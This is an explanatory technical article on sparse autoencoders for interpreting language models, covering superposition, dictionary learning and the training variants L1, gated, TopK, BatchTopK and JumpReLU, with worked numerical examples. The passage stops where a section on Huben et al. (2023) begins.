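# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting trained language models: method, evidence and computational cost

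## Why are single neurons hard to interpret, and what might replace them?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret a larger one. They train it on the numbers that a trained language model computes internally, and it learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions. They hope each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or an open quotation. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and it came into wide use from 2023 on. Researchers turned to it because single neurons, the obvious unit to study, had mostly proved hard to interpret.

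### Inside a transformer

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes pieces of a single character. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model in which one Arabic letter can take up two tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which look up a vector for each token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

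Each part reads the token's vector, computes something and adds the result back in, rather than overwriting the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and this way of looking at transformers owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores predict the next token.

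A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function (in the simplest case ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) and writes the result back along its own fixed direction. An activation is the whole vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. It can be the outputs of the MLP's neurons or the contents of the residual stream, and *d* is its length.

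The weights start out random. During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts them over a very large body of text so that the model predicts each next token better. Bricken and colleagues used 100 billion tokens even for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The objective rewards only good predictions, so no neuron has to mean anything in particular. The interpretability work described here begins after pretraining and keeps the weights of the model under study, called the subject model, frozen.

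### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as the neurons in certain image classifiers that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. One neuron in the 512-neuron model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer who sees it fire learns very little about what the model has detected. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one.

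A concept may also have no neuron of its own. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the same model's training tokens. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. The model still represents the script. A sparse autoencoder found a direction that closely tracks Arabic, and removing that direction's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The direction draws on at least 27 neurons with appreciable weight, and the neuron that correlates with it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

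There is some reason to treat neurons as the unit of interpretation. The nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which can encourage the network to align concepts with individual neurons. This reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating that space and applying the inverse rotation to every weight that reads from it would change every coordinate but leave the model's outputs identical. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes neurons as a privileged basis, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream.

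### Features as directions

What might replace the neuron is a direction, and the case for it rests on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature, that is, each property of the input it keeps track of, as a direction in activation space. An activation *x* is then roughly a weighted sum

$$x \approx a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + \dots$$

where $g_j$ is the direction of feature *j* and $a_j$ says how strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from architecture. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of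 a feature, and whether features are real units of the model remains in dispute.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores more features than its activation has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. The hypothesis implies that neurons will be polysemantic, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

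Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, as a two-dimensional example can show. Suppose three features, A, B and C, have unit directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (-0.5, 0.87) and C = (-0.5, -0.87). The dot product of any two directions is -0.5. We can read a feature from an activation by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

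| Features present (strength) | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Reading after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | (1, 0) | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A (1) and B (1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A (1) and B (0.5) | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, -0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A (1), B (1) and C (1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Although three features share two dimensions, a feature that is active alone can be read exactly. When two features are active at equal strength, each reads at half its true value. If one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out and all read as zero.

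So the scheme works only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 3% of tokens contain at least one feature, and only about 1% of those contain two or more. If each were present on half of all tokens, more than half of the tokens with any feature would contain two or more, which would interfere with each other. Sparsity is a plausible assumption for language, because most tokens are unrelated to any given person, place or programming language.

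Elhage and colleagues tested whether toy models would learn such an arrangement through training. They trained a small network to compress artificial feature vectors into fewer dimensions and then recover the originals, using the read-out just described plus a learned offset. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were dense, and placed them at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

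The step that zeroes negative values is essential. For a purely linear network, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \left(1-\lVert g_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(g_j \cdot g_i)^2$$

with $I_i$ the importance of feature *i*. The left-hand sum charges for features that the network fails to represent, the right-hand sum for overlap. With three features of importance 1, the triangle costs nothing on the left and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 on the right. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping C costs 1 in all, so the linear network gains nothing from squeezing C in at full length. Add the zeroing step and consider inputs with a single active feature. Every overlap in the triangle is negative and vanishes, so the cost falls to zero, while dropping C still costs 1.

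Superposition can therefore arise when toy models are trained. Which features are represented depends partly on how common they are. In the later, larger toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tend to be represented better. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives only indirect evidence of superposition in real language models. Superposition would explain the polysemantic neurons that people observe, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over, and they are least confident that the neat geometry does.

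### Dictionary learning

If a subject model does store its features this way, recovering them is an old problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, also cited as Huben et al.) states it as follows. Each of many vectors $x_i$ is a combination $\sum_j a_{i,j}\, g_j$ of unknown directions $g_j$, with most of the strengths $a_{i,j}$ equal to zero. The task is to find a dictionary of directions that contains a close match for every $g_j$. The researcher sees only the $x_i$ and doesn't know the directions, their strengths or how many directions there are.

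The task would be hopeless without the sparsity condition, because many mixtures of directions can produce the same activation. In the triangle example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B at strength 1, from A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1, or from infinitely many other mixtures, since A, B and C add up to zero. If strengths cannot be negative, only one of these mixtures leaves C out, and sparse dictionary learning favors it. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard even when the directions are known, so practical methods approximate it.

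The problem took its modern form in the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small images that correspond to the directions $g_j$. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when many weights are in use. One penalty they tried was the sum of the weights' absolute values, now called the L1 penalty. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for each patch and slightly adjusting the basis functions to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

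Olshausen and Field's sparse coding algorithm learned 192 functions from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten nature photographs. Most were localised edges at a particular angle and scale, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for orthogonal directions of greatest variance, did not find such edges. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images made from known sparse components, and it recovered the components even where they overlapped. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on codes with more elements than input dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

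Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the idea to a transformer. Earlier work had split the fixed vector for a word like "apple" into parts such as "fruit", "dessert" and "mobile&IT". Yun and colleagues did the same for vectors that depend on context, fitting one dictionary to the activations from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer model with frozen weights. They could find no meaning in the raw coordinates, but they could in many dictionary directions. One direction responded to the word "left" in all its senses at the input, but by layer 4 only to "left" as in departing. For this one word, a simple classifier using only the strength of that direction could identify verb uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for part-of-speech tagging.

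Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each activation. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture (2022) tested a much cruder method, an autoencoder with one hidden layer trained to reproduce its input under an L1 penalty. Somewhat to their surprise, it recovered the true directions on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, as long as the penalty stayed within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. It also worked when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

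The results on a small six-layer language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features, more so than with the artificial data, and Sharkey later suspected that too little training was the cause. Based on a very tentative estimate of the number of features, the team also feared that the method might take more compute than training the language model itself. Sharkey came to regret publishing that estimate.

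### Building sparsity in from the start

Decomposing a model after training is attractive because it cannot make the model worse. But it requires undoing whatever superposition pretraining has produced, at a scale that Elhage and colleagues expected to be a major engineering problem. The alternative is to pretrain a model that doesn't need decomposing.

The direct approach, forcing most neurons to stay silent on any given token, did not work. Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for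 two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, but the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, eventually leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activations, with one in four nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

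The string-closing circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the point where the string has to close. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand and chose them because they seemed simple, so these are favourable cases. The approach also seems to make individual weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have an individual explanation, far more than in dense models.

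Weight-sparse models, however, are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that these models will ever match the strongest ones. They had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A new sparse model also doesn't explain a dense model that people already use. In preliminary experiments, the team tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's own activations.

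## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one place in the frozen subject model. The autoencoder learns to reproduce each activation from a few active latents. A latent is one hidden unit of the autoencoder together with its learned direction. Training methods differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small.

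### Collecting the activations

Researchers first choose a layer and a site within it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so the autoencoder needs less compute, and they thought a middle layer was likely to contain abstract features. They also hoped that the residual stream would help with features spread across several layers, because it adds up the outputs of many layers. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted one with many features that was not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

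In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained separate autoencoders on three sites per layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.

Next, the subject model processes a large body of text, usually similar to its pretraining data. Each token yields one activation per site, and each activation is a training example. Cunningham and colleagues used between 5 and 50 million activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, after finding that more data made the latents subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text or pad it to a fixed length.

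Researchers shuffle the activations because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to share a topic. Without shuffling, the autoencoder would train on one topic at a time. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle within buckets of about a million activations and suspect that a perfect shuffle would add little, though they did not test this systematically. Some teams save the activations to disk first, and others generate them during training.

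The activations also need a common scale, because their typical length can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, its squared errors are a hundred times as large, but a penalty on the latents' strengths is only ten times as large, so the same penalty setting has a tenth of the relative weight. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations from a site by one constant so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they build the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that the autoencoder works on raw activations. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates and scale each activation separately to length 1, which discards the differences in length between tokens.

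### Encoding, decoding and the loss

For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers and an autoencoder with $n$ latents, Bricken and colleagues compute

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of $d$ numbers, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ columns of $d$ numbers, with one row or column per latent. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per latent, and the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ holds one number per coordinate of the activation. The vector $c$ lists the strengths of the $n$ latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

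The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, the centre of the data, from its input. It then takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row and adds that latent's bias to get the latent's pre-activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, and the result is the latent's strength. The decoder multiplies each latent's column by its strength, sums the columns and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back.

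The three-direction example from the previous section used the same read-out, but with known directions instead of learned ones. Suppose the learned directions are A = (1, 0), B = (-0.5, 0.87) and C = (-0.5, -0.87), the encoder's rows are these vectors, and the biases are zero. The activation (2, 0), which is A at strength 2, has pre-activations 2, -1 and -1. ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

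Rewarding accurate reconstruction alone would not reliably lead to such directions. An autoencoder with at least 2*d* latents can copy every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. In two dimensions, this takes four latents, with directions (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1), and any rotation of the four works equally well. The loss therefore includes a charge for activity:

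$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which needs no absolute values because strengths cannot be negative. The researchers choose $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. They would rather limit L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count changes only in jumps, so it gives the optimiser no gradient to follow.

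Training repeats one step many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of activations, typically a few thousand. The autoencoder encodes and decodes the batch, and the training program averages the loss over it. The program then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each of the autoencoder's weights and biases. An optimiser, usually Adam, adjusts these weights and biases slightly to lower the loss.

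After training, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Column *j*, written $w_j$ from here on, is the direction of latent *j*, and the encoder computes how strongly that latent is active on any new text. Training does not assign a meaning to a latent, so researchers look for one afterwards, often by reading the passages on which the latent is most active.

### Tied weights and unit-length directions

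Each latent has two vectors, a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues tied them, using one vector for both, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory for the weights and makes it clear which vector is the learned direction. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it reduced performance somewhat on MLP activations, where separate matrices kept more latents in use.

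In a comment published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated it, argued against tying the encoder's weights to the decoder's. The decoder's column should match the feature's direction, but the encoder's row has to distinguish the feature from similar ones. In Nanda's autoencoder, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions.

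A feature's encoder row can differ from its decoder column when features overlap. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has direction (0.8, 0.6). A tied encoder uses the row (1, 0) for the first feature, so it gives that feature a strength of 0.8 when only the second is present. The row (1, -1.33) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. This row has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0), which is still the right decoder column. Later recipes, including those of Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues, start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two change separately.

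The length of the decoder columns matters because the L1 penalty depends only on the latents' strengths. A latent with strength 2 and column (1, 0) contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction and adds a penalty of 2λ. With strength 1 and column (2, 0), it makes the same contribution but adds a penalty of only λ. By shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns further, training could bring the penalty close to zero without making the autoencoder any sparser.

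To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues hold every column at length 1. Lieberum and colleagues do so by rescaling the columns after each update. They also remove the part of the gradient that points along a column, since it would only change the length. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes another solution, which multiplies each strength by the length of its column inside the penalty:

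$$\lambda \sum_j c_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

Halving a strength and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the columns can have any length during training. Anthropic's team considered this the most important change to its recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, the team rescales the columns to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match, without changing any reconstruction.

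### Why an L1 penalty shrinks the strengths

Even with the loophole closed, the L1 penalty makes strengths too low. Take the activation (2, 0) again, let A be the only active latent, and set $\lambda$ to 0.4. If A has strength $c$, the loss is

$$(2-c)^2 + 0.4\,c$$

At the correct strength of 2, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.8. But the loss is lowest at $c = 1.8$, where its derivative, $-2(2-c) + 0.4$, is zero and its value is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Training therefore favours the reconstruction (1.8, 0) over the perfect one.

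When a latent is active on its own, the L1 penalty reduces its activation by λ/2, whatever its true strength. Here the reduction is 0.2, which is a tenth of a strength of 2 and half of a strength of 0.4. Any feature with a strength below 0.2 is reduced to zero. The lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty, has the same bias.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage in trained autoencoders. Their measure, the ratio by which reconstructions are systematically too short, would be 0.9 in the example. It fell further below 1 as they raised $\lambda$. They also tried to correct the shrinkage by freezing the directions of a finished autoencoder and training only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but explained only a small part of their own design's advantage, so the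 L1 penalty seems to lead to worse directions as well.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" attributes the problem to the ReLU autoencoder's use of one number, the latent's strength, for two purposes. The latent counts as active if its strength is above zero, and the size of the strength sets how much of the direction to use. Only the first purpose needs a sparsity penalty. The paper's gated autoencoder computes two values for each latent, a gate that switches the latent on if it is positive and a separate strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In the example, the penalty may pull the gate down to 1.8, but the latent stays on because 1.8 is positive, and its strength can still be 2.

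Both computations share the same encoder directions, so a gated autoencoder has only 2*n* more parameters than a standard one. No gradient passes back through the gate's yes-or-no decision, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a loss term that trains the gate values themselves to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Running the decoder twice raises the computation per update by 50%. Total training time usually grows by much less, because producing or loading the activations takes up much of that time.

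### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. Their TopK autoencoder, based on an idea that Makhzani and Frey published in 2013, keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the pre-activations 2, -1 and -1 become 2, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns (2, 0). The strength stays at 2 because the loss no longer includes a penalty that would shrink it.

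Gao and colleagues checked trained autoencoders for shrinkage by holding the decoder and the selection of active latents fixed and searching for latent strengths that would reconstruct each activation better. These strengths were higher on average than the original ones in ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed the originals down, but not in TopK autoencoders.

TopK also simplifies tuning. A researcher who wants 32 active latents per token sets *k* to 32, whereas with an L1 penalty they would have to train with several values of $\lambda$ and measure the L0 each one produces. However, TopK adds computation because it requires a partial sort of all the pre-activations on every token.

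The fixed number is also a weakness, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, since some tokens probably need more latents than others. The activation (0.5, 0.87) contains both A and B, and with *k* = 1 the autoencoder has to drop one of them. With *k* = 2, it can keep two latents on (2, 0), which needs only one. This does no harm in the example, because the remaining pre-activations are negative and Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU. In an autoencoder with thousands of latents, however, the *k* largest pre-activations are almost always positive, so when an activation needs fewer than *k* latents, the autoencoder also keeps some that respond weakly.

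TopK autoencoders also adapt to the *k* used in training. If researchers later allow slightly more latents per token, reconstruction improves a little, but with many more it becomes substantially worse. Gao and colleagues prevented this by adding one eighth of the loss at 4*k* to the loss at *k*, though this made reconstruction slightly worse at *k* itself.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the average number of active latents instead. For a batch of *m* activations, they keep the *m* × *k* largest pre-activations in the whole batch, wherever these occur. The three-direction autoencoder with *k* = 1 can serve as an illustration:

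| Activation | Pre-activations of A, B, C | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, -1, -1 | A | A |
| (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, -2 | A or B | A and B |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | any one, at strength 0 | none |

BatchTopK activates more latents for tokens where they are more useful. In one of the autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The beginning-of-text marker, whose activation carries little information, was among the tokens that activated very few. BatchTopK also gave better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether people could interpret the latents, but they expected little difference from TopK because the designs are so similar.

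Selecting across a batch makes whether a latent is active on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They average the smallest activation kept in each of many batches, then set every pre-activation below that average to zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method, and reports training all its autoencoders with BatchTopK before switching to a threshold.

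### JumpReLU

A threshold can also be part of training from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$ and replace ReLU with

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the pre-activations 2, -1 and -1 again become 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0).

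JumpReLU has an advantage over ReLU when a feature is absent but others overlap with it. Suppose this overlap gives the absent feature's latent a pre-activation of 0.3. ReLU outputs 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 would remove the false positive, but would also reduce a pre-activation of 2 to 1.7 when the feature is present. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.3 to zero and keeps the 2 unchanged.

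The loss charges for the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert c\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_0$ counts the strengths that are not zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, latent A costs 0.4 at any strength. A strength of 2 gives a loss of 0.4 and a strength of 1.8 gives 0.44, so the incentive to shrink has gone.

The threshold is hard to train because its gradient is zero for nearly every activation. If latent A's pre-activation is 2, for example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. In a large collection of activations, however, a few pre-activations lie between 0.5 and 0.51, and raising the threshold sets the latent to zero for those. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with the threshold.

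Consider a latent that works alone. Each time it falls silent at strength $\theta$, the reconstruction error rises by $\theta^2$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda$. As the threshold rises, the average loss changes at the rate

$$(\theta^2-\lambda)\,p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, that is, how common values close to $\theta$ are. With $\theta$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 0.4, the bracket is -0.15, so a higher threshold lowers the loss. The best threshold is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63. Below that strength, using the latent costs more than it saves.

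Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general formula for many latents and estimate it from each batch with a straight-through estimator. The autoencoder computes its output with the real jump, but the training program treats the jump as a steep ramp when it computes the gradient. Pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold can then move the threshold up or down. With a threshold of 0.5 and a window of width 0.001, only pre-activations between 0.4995 and 0.5005 have this effect. A wider window makes the estimate less noisy because it uses more examples, but it also biases the estimate. Lieberum and colleagues found that if the window is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. The encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient from the count, so training adjusts them only to improve reconstruction.

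JumpReLU needs neither a sort nor a second run of the decoder, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. However, $\lambda$ again controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a chosen sparsity takes several training runs. Compared with gated autoencoders, JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they make up less than 0.06% of the latents in autoencoders with a width of about 131,000.

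In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability team changed the penalty again, describing JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty of $\lambda \tanh(4\,c_j \lVert w_j\rVert)$ for each latent, where $c_j$ is the latent's strength and $w_j$ is its column. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. The penalty is 0.96λ for a latent with a strength of 0.5 and a column of length 1, and almost exactly λ if the strength is 2. The total penalty is therefore nearly proportional to the number of active latents, but weak latents still receive a gradient from it. The team also lets the straight-through gradients reach all the weights, rather than only the thresholds.

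### Latents that stop activating

In all these designs, some latents can permanently stop activating during training. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. This is a practical cut-off, and a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens could also be labelled dead.

Latents stay dead because a latent normally learns only from tokens on which it is active. When its strength is zero, its column adds nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no gradient. ReLU also passes no gradient back to the encoder row. An L1 penalty makes dead latents more likely because it pushes down the strength of every active latent, while the reconstruction error pushes up only those whose directions are useful. Early in training, most directions are still close to random. The L1 penalty kills off latents before they find a useful direction, according to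 a note on almost-never-active latents in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles. TopK has no such penalty, but a latent that never ranks among the *k* largest gets no gradient either.

The share of dead latents grew with width in the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty. It was about 2% at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest autoencoder therefore had about 12 million working latents.

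Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling, which meant resetting their encoder weights at intervals during training to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Later recipes try to prevent latents from dying. Many start with $\lambda$ at zero and raise it gradually, which lets latents learn a direction before the penalty takes full effect. Anthropic's 2024 recipe combined such a warm-up with the new penalty and an encoder initialized as the decoder's transpose. Less than 1% of the latents were dead, and the team stopped resampling. Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left by the active ones.

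Anthropic's 2025 recipe also adds a very small penalty that pushes latents below their threshold back towards it, so that even an inactive latent receives some gradient. The recipe sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each activation, far more than at the end of training. This gives every latent a chance to learn before the sparsity penalty reduces the number that are active.

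### A current recipe: Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, combine many of these elements. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on all the Gemma 3 models between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, at the same three sites per layer as in the first Gemma Scope. The main settings are the same for every run:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Scale of activations | mean squared length of 1 |
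| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Optimiser | Adam, without momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.00007, rising from a tenth of this over the first 1,000 steps |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | rises from 0 over the first 50,000 steps |
| Thresholds | start at 0.001, with a gradient window of width 0.001 |
| Decoder columns | start random, rescaled to length 1 after every update |
| Encoder | starts as the decoder's transpose, then changes separately |

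The learning rate warms up over about 4 million activations, which keeps the first updates small. $\lambda$ warms up over about 205 million activations, five times as many as in the first Gemma Scope, where the warm-up lasted 10,000 steps.

The sparsity penalty has changed too. Instead of charging a fixed amount per active latent, McDougall and colleagues choose a target $L^*$ for the number of active latents and penalise the squared distance from it:

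$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\lVert c\rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is 4λ for a token with 60 active latents and 16λ for one with 70. It is also 4λ for a token with 40, so it pushes the number up when it is too low. Researchers can choose the sparsity in advance, as with TopK, but the number of active latents can still vary between tokens. The targets in Gemma Scope 2 range from 10 to 150.

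A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often. At an aggressive setting, it eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The autoencoders also use Matryoshka training, in which smaller groups of latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

Other settings also work. Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses batches of 32,768 activations, raises $\lambda$ throughout the run, and has a learning rate of 0.0002 that falls to zero over the last fifth of training. Anthropic's team says it has not extensively tested its choices one by one, so it is hard to tell which of them matter.

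McDougall and colleagues started with the autoencoders for the pretrained Gemma 3 models and continued training them on conversations to suit the versions that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The prompts came from public collections, and the Gemma models generated the responses. This was faster than training from scratch, and it makes the latents before and after instruction tuning easier to compare.

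A few autoencoders went through a short final phase of training, in which the reconstruction replaces the real activation inside the subject model and the loss also measures how far the resulting predictions depart from the original ones. The reconstruction error alone treats two errors of equal length as equally bad, even if one hardly affects the subject model's predictions and the other changes them completely. In this phase, the gradients pass through the later layers of the subject model, but the updates change only the autoencoder.

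## What did Huben et al. (2023) show?

In autumn 2023, two groups independently trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on language models and tested at length whether people could interpret the latents. One group posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September 2023. The preprint lists Hoagy Cunningham as first author, so many researchers cite the paper as Cunningham et al. (2023). The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 lists Robert Huben first, so it is also cited as Huben et al. The other group, at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023.

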